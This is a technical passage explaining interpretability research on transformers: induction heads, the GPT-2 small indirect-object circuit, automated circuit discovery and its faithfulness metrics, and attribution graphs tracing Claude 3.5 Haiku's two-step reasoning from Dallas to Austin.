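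Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to statistics about adjacent tokens plus "skip-trigrams", which are rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', make 'mind' more likely next". Each head stores which tokens to attend to separately from what information to move from them, so it cannot implement an arbitrary set of these rules. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do so for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

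*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer could do induction only if it were exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be. But one small change to the architecture removes the difficulty. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, blended each position's key with the key before it:

new key_j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

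Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The blend does the job of the previous-token head, and it gave one-layer models an ability to learn from context that they otherwise lacked.

### What each head looks like alone

Someone studying single units would find that the first head attends to the previous token on any text, but this does not suggest that the head has anything to do with repetition. The second head seems to attend to odd places, such as a surname in one sentence and the start of the text in the next. On repeated random tokens, however, it always attends to the token that followed the last copy of the current one. Studying an induction head alone can therefore show what it does, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour. But the behaviour doesn't explain how the head finds the right place, since the word "Dursley" alone doesn't indicate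 that "Mr" came before it.

Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head at the second "Mr" attends to the first "Mr" and copies its position number. The later head adds one to that number and attends to the token at that position. The earlier head's output therefore enters the later head's queries instead of its keys. The later head would be called an induction head under either mechanism, but in this one the earlier head is not a previous-token head. An induction head can also be part of a larger circuit.

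The simple account of two heads is incomplete even for small models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces everything that is unimportant under a hypothesis with activations from other texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the method, the first version of the hypothesis recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance. A refined version, in which heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, recovered 86%. This fits a correction Olah added to the 2021 paper after finding a software bug. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

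### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured in-context learning as the average loss at token 50 minus the average loss at token 500, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

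In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when it recurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new mistake is good evidence for induction, since a general improvement would not have caused it.

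The timing could still have another cause. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may learn to combine layers in general during this window, which would allow other circuits to form too. They also had only 15 snapshots of training for the large models. The change may be sudden because neither head helps much without the other, although previous-token heads can have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

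Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing these heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but that result is harder to interpret because heads and MLPs can work together. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. The comparison is uneven because an MLP is much larger than one head, but the result shows that copying doesn't depend on attention alone.

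Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models. They offered examples instead, from a model with 13 billion weights. One of its induction heads also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Such heads seem to match similar things as well as identical ones, but a few hand-picked heads cannot show how much of in-context learning works this way. The paper rates its own evidence as follows:

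| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later ablations support the claim for tasks that consist mainly of repeating patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from three models on a task with artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) that induction heads also matter more than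 random heads when a model has to recall a list in order.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Most people instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". An induction head cannot copy "Cairo" from a prompt that doesn't contain it. Even if the head loosely matched "Egypt" to "China", it would copy "Beijing".

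*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose output seems to represent the task, such as "name the capital". To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head is a function-vector head. Only some of these heads also behave like induction heads.

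Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, but function-vector heads still tended to have higher induction scores than most other heads. Removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that were also function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

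On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads, by contrast, mattered more in all but the smaller models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads only by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, but they still selected the two kinds of head by different criteria. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a score based only on where a head attends misses what the head copies, which is part of what makes it an induction head.

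Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them later, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and that researchers could test this by interfering with induction heads during training.

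### Training with less copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying. For example, if "Mr Dursley" had already occurred, predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mr" did not count towards the loss.

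After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A third model, trained with equally many tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so a general loss of training signal did not explain the altered model's low accuracy. The altered model showed no sudden change, and only one of its 128 heads became a strong induction head by the paper's measure, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

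The altered model nevertheless learned few-shot tasks whose answers it could not simply copy. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When cases where the right answer happened to occur in one of the examples are excluded, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads, and they mattered for its answers.

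This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden change. It is weaker evidence against induction as a stepping stone, because some copying ability remained and might have been enough. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses only one training run per model. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the in-context learning score for tokens that copying cannot predict, the sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model, so the jump reported in 2022 probably reflected copying more than in-context learning as a whole.

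Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models of up to 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer; a "grown" model started with four layers and gained more by copying layers during training; and a "looped" model ran the same eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the score that Olsson and colleagues used. But when a larger share of the induction heads was removed, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in its original four layers.

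## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and how a circuit is found and tested

The sensible next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In sentences like this, GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current word last time, would instead produce "the". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the model's answer back through 26 of its 144 attention heads. By 2024 this was the most studied circuit in any language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

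Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

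### From the repeated name to the missing one

A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, seven groups of heads carry it out:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it is |
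| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", fetch this record from the second "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |

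The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they must attend to "Mary" to produce the right answer. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make this happen by adding the information they fetched to the name movers' queries, which steers attention away from the first "John".

The fetched record has two parts, the repeated name and the place where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had other names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same names but "Mary" and "John" had traded places in the opening clause, the record pointed to the wrong position. The logit difference then fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". A simple sum roughly fits all six combinations they tried:

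logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, "position" is 1 if the record points to the first "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". "Name" is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". When both are correct, the formula gives 3.30. Position matters more than twice as much as name.

In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Nobody could have guessed this from the induction heads' label, "continues repeated text". The label is accurate, but continuing the repeated text at the second "John" would mean predicting "went", which doesn't help in choosing between the names. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the pointer.

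### Working backwards with path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the output and working back. At each stage they chose a receiver, such as the final logits, and looked for heads that affect it without going through any other head. Their version of path patching runs the model four times:

1. Run it on the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and save every head's output again.
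3. Run it on the original sentence, but give the head under test its output from step 2 and hold all other heads at their outputs from step 1. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more with only the receiver's input replaced, and let everything after that compute as normal. Record the change in the logit difference.

The sentence in step 2 has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the swap removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name should come next.

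With the logits as the receiver, replacing any of three heads, called name movers, greatly lowered the logit difference, while replacing either of two others, called negative name movers, raised it. Wang and colleagues then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. In two more rounds, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads and then the previous-token heads.

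They also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's output-value matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, but below 20% of the time for an average head.

### Heads that take over, and heads that push the other way

Most groups contain several heads that do similar work. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any similar heads. The model should have lost its preference for "Mary" if no other heads copied the answer, but the logit difference fell by just 5% because other heads increased their contribution.

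Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, and removing them causes later heads to add 2.8 more, so the total falls by only 0.2. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they produce most of the logit difference in the intact model. The backups would look unimportant too, because they contribute little while the name movers are present. Path patching to the logits avoids underestimating the name movers by holding every other head at its original output, so that none can compensate. Wang and colleagues had to repeat the search with the name movers removed to find the backups.

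Wang and colleagues selected the eight backups from heads outside the other groups, choosing those whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

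Some of the compensation came from the two negative name movers. In the intact model, these heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Once the name movers were removed, the negative name movers lowered the score of "Mary" less, and one of them even began to raise it. With both negative name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference was 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model. With only one removed, it was 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which.

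Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that work against the right answer help the model hedge, which would explain why training produces them. A language model's loss is logarithmic, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. Raising the probability of a name from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1 when that name is right. When the other name is right, its probability has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the loss by 2.3. A model that is sometimes wrong can therefore lower its average loss by being less confident.

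### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit heads the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. In these tests, M is the full model, C is the circuit, C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K, and F is the average logit difference. They computed F(C) by ablating every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

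faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality of head v, given K = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The first should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87%.

Incompleteness should be small for every K inside the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model should perform about equally well after losing the same heads. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if K is that whole circuit, C \ K is empty and fails, while M \ K still works because the second circuit remains. The simpler completeness ratio, which ablates the whole circuit at once, tests only this case.

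The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups, and subsets built up one head at a time to make the score as bad as possible. The first two methods gave small scores. The third found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of their test. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

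The minimality test checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers choose a set K of other heads to remove, and the head should still affect the circuit's score after K is removed. For the S-inhibition heads, K was the rest of the group. With all four removed, the circuit scored 0.24, and keeping one raised this to between 0.43 and 1.01. All 26 heads passed, but each only had to change the score by 1% of the model's logit difference. Two of the backup heads changed it just from 0.41 to 0.45.

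A smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison shows most clearly why the extra tests are useful. It has 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did, and by faithfulness alone it would be judged the better explanation. But it is less complete. Removing the name movers leaves it with no heads that copy names, while the model performs almost as well without them.

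### Searching for circuits automatically

This search took a great deal of patching and judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the part in which researchers test which connections matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with all of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges and works from the output back to the input. It replaces what flows along one edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, then measures how far the model's predictions have moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC removes the edge for good if

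KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold the user sets. With τ = 0.05, an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22 goes, and one that raises it to 0.30 stays. If either of two edges can do the same job, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the result can depend on the order.

On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The nine included S-inhibition heads and name movers, and were enough to do the task. But the run used 50 prompts from a single template, and it missed the negative heads. Those appeared only at a much lower threshold, which returned 443 edges and included many heads outside the published circuit.

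The circuit ACDC finds depends heavily on the measure it uses. When Conmy and colleagues set ACDC to keep the logit difference high, it never found the negative heads, because removing them raises the logit difference. The KL divergence counts any departure from the model's predictions as an error. To compare the two measures, they scored how well ACDC separates the edges of the hand-found circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with the KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference.

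These scores are based on the assumption that the hand-found circuit is correct, which is questionable. For the comparison, Conmy and colleagues took each pair of groups that Wang and colleagues had linked and drew an edge between every head in one group and every head in the other. With the MLPs included, this gave 1,041 edges. The original 87% came from ablating heads, so it does not show that each of these edges matters. An algorithm that leaves some of them out may be more accurate than the hand-found circuit.

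ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of all edges at once:

effect of an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the logit difference changes as the activation changes. If an edge carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.2. The model runs forwards once on each prompt and backwards once to get all the gradients. This method, edge attribution patching, then keeps the edges with the largest effects in either direction, so it can also find negative heads.

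Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the published circuit had an estimated effect larger than 0.25. Edges from name movers tended to have negative scores, and edges from negative name movers tended to have positive scores, as expected from the published account.

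However, the estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects that actual patching produced. The formula is accurate only if the effect changes linearly from the clean to the corrupted activation, and for some edges it doesn't. The formula also can't be used with the KL divergence, because the intact model's divergence from itself is 0, the minimum, so every gradient there is 0.

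Both methods need a new search for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead trained a single program to remove edges from GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, including four wordings of the indirect-object task. The program also found circuits for seven tasks it had not trained on, but a separate search for each task still finds smaller circuits with less computation. All three methods only locate a circuit, so none would have been enough to show that an induction head was serving as a pointer.

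### What the 87% depends on

In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues rescored the published circuit with small changes to the method. The scores ranged from below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues ablated heads. But their account also specifies which heads are connected and at which words, so the test that matches it most closely ablates every edge outside the circuit and treats each position separately. On that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered the score, as did ablating without distinguishing between positions. Prompts that began with "John and Mary" scored higher than those that began with "Mary and John".

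The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. They also found that scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to 0. Still, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others may match the model's average without reproducing its computation.

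The choice of ablation partly defines what the circuit has to explain, so no single version of the test is the right one. Averaging over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model expect a name. The 87% figure is a fair measure of how well the circuit chooses the name under one version of the test, but not a general measure of how much of the behaviour Wang and colleagues explained.

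### Other wordings

Even with the ablation fixed, a circuit might work only for the sentences used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with seven versions of the indirect-object task. In one, two people give a drink to a third. Another uses the passive voice, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each version, they found a circuit with a refined form of edge attribution patching, keeping 5% of the model's edges. They then scored each circuit on other versions that differed in one respect.

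A circuit failed to transfer if it scored worse on the new version than that version's own circuit did, by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of versions, and in neither direction for the other pair. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred both ways for 43 of 136 pairs, one way for 86 and neither way for 7.

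A modest drop could count as a failure, because the allowance for chance was between 3 and 10 percentage points for GPT-2 small on this task. The model also gets only 61% of the three-person sentences right, and a circuit for a task the model often fails is hard to interpret. One-way transfer has several possible explanations, for instance that one circuit contains the other's mechanism plus something more. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. An algorithm found all these circuits, so the results do not directly test the one Wang and colleagues found by hand from sentences with the names in either order.

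Rai and colleagues also showed that a good score can hide such a mixture. They combined indirect-object prompts with prompts that repeat a list of names. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the repeated lists scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, which is worse than no circuit. A single circuit found on the combined prompts scored 0.63 on both tasks. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the two scores might think they had found one mechanism. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend sorting prompts by which edges matter for them before looking for circuits.

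### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to complete A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five sets for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

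The circuits contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only for one range also helped with tokens from the others, which suggests that they weren't specialized. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated runs on the same range also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and that small differences in the data determine which one.

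A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that rely on different components, and their procedure detected the difference. It could still miss very small effects, and it did not cover token positions or features inside a component.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the test keeps whole components or individual connections. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the algorithm selected only one. In these experiments, doing so raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, which made incomplete circuits look good and hid the differences between them. For the indirect-object circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found that testing individual connections gave a higher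 score, so the direction of the error depends on the circuit and the measure.

Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the sentences, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the tokens were, which may be why the two papers from 2026 seem to disagree. Their results agree where their tasks are most alike, since all nine pairs of repeated-sequence tasks that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in both directions. Both papers also support testing each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding much from a difference in edges.

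### What survives of the original account

The steps in the original account have better support than the exact list of heads or the score of 87%. Some of the evidence for them does not depend on ablation. The name movers' weights copy names, and the account led to a correct prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. On these prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

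The account also has gaps that no choice of ablation would close. Wang and colleagues do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They left the MLPs intact throughout, and ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model prefer the wrong name. The circuit therefore explains how information about the names moves between words, but not what the MLPs do with it.

It is also unclear how far the account extends. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work that found consistent circuits for this task across Pythia models of different sizes, and other 2024 work in which the GPT-2 circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the answer in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, but some of those heads do not attend to either name.

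## From Dallas to Austin, and what the nodes of a circuit should be

Completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowledge of the world, unlike the indirect-object task, where both names are in the prompt. A model could do this in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorized that "Austin" tends to follow such words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the intermediate step, Texas, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

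A circuit made only of attention heads, like the indirect-object circuit, would leave out the MLPs. The Anthropic researchers also considered neurons too polysemantic to serve as nodes, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs and traced the answer through its features. Others have since traced the answer to the same question through ordinary neurons, or tried pieces of the weight matrices as nodes. The choice of node affects how many nodes a circuit has and whether anyone can interpret it.

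### A substitute for the MLPs

The substitute is a transcoder, the same kind of tool that supplied the two "green" features in Anthropic's later test of connections. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP through many rarely active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

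a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output. E and D are matrices of trained weights. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to 0. Training brings ŷ close to the real output and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

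Letting features write to several layers shortens the circuit. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented all seven with features in layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

If transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, their errors accumulate from layer to layer. In an 18-layer model, the version with every MLP replaced predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test cases were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

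To study one prompt, they run the original model on it, save the attention weights and the factors that rescale the stream, and hold these fixed in the substitute. They also add an error node for each MLP at each position, which supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simply

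edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2.5. "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into it, "say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.2. The edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.2, so the total is 3 and the feature becomes active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.8, so this invented feature needs both.

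Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the answer. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2 / 3.4 = 59% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 80% of the input to the answer, "Texas" has an influence of 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.47 along this path. A node's full influence is the sum over all its paths to the answer.

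Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group related features by hand into supernodes and draw the connections between the supernodes.

### The Texas step

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, "capital" features excite "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The shortcut reaches "say Austin" without going through the "Texas" features.

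Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main connections in Haiku itself. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

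They then tried to replace Texas with another state. They identified a group of "California" features using the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the inhibition experiments, because general damage might stop Haiku from answering "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the chosen state. Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

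The swap shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original "Austin" answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The researchers also had some freedom to choose how strongly to intervene and in which layers, and they often chose the layers where the effect was largest. But they settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

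A graph can also contradict what the researchers expected. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to pick the rhyme on reaching the last word. Changing these features affected the last word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

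### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One cause is the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error, which was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops at them. When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled letters and odd capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had led Haiku to refuse.

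The graphs also show only active features, although an explanation can depend on an inactive one. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions someone well known. To explain why the model answers such a question, researchers have to know that the suppressed features exist and add them to the graph.

A substitute that matches the model on one prompt may still react differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the substitute and the model in the same way, the two diverged more with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for connections between nearby layers than for predicting the effects of an edit many layers later.

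### The same question in ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they measured the wrong thing. Earlier comparisons often used the numbers in an MLP's output. Each of these numbers is a sum of contributions from all the MLP's neurons, and no non-linear function acts on it separately. Using the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

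The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and kept the highest-ranked ones. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The circuits were as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. The test did not include cross-layer transcoders, so it does not show that neurons match those too.

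Part of the improvement came from RelP, a better way of estimating effects. Like Anthropic's method, it holds attention and the rescaling factors fixed so the contributions add up. It also corrects for double counting in neurons that multiply two inputs. If a neuron computes 4 × 2 = 8, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 4 × 2 for one and 2 × 4 for the other, a total of 16. RelP halves both so they sum to 8. The researchers used these approximations only to choose neurons, and measured the resulting circuits in the unaltered model.

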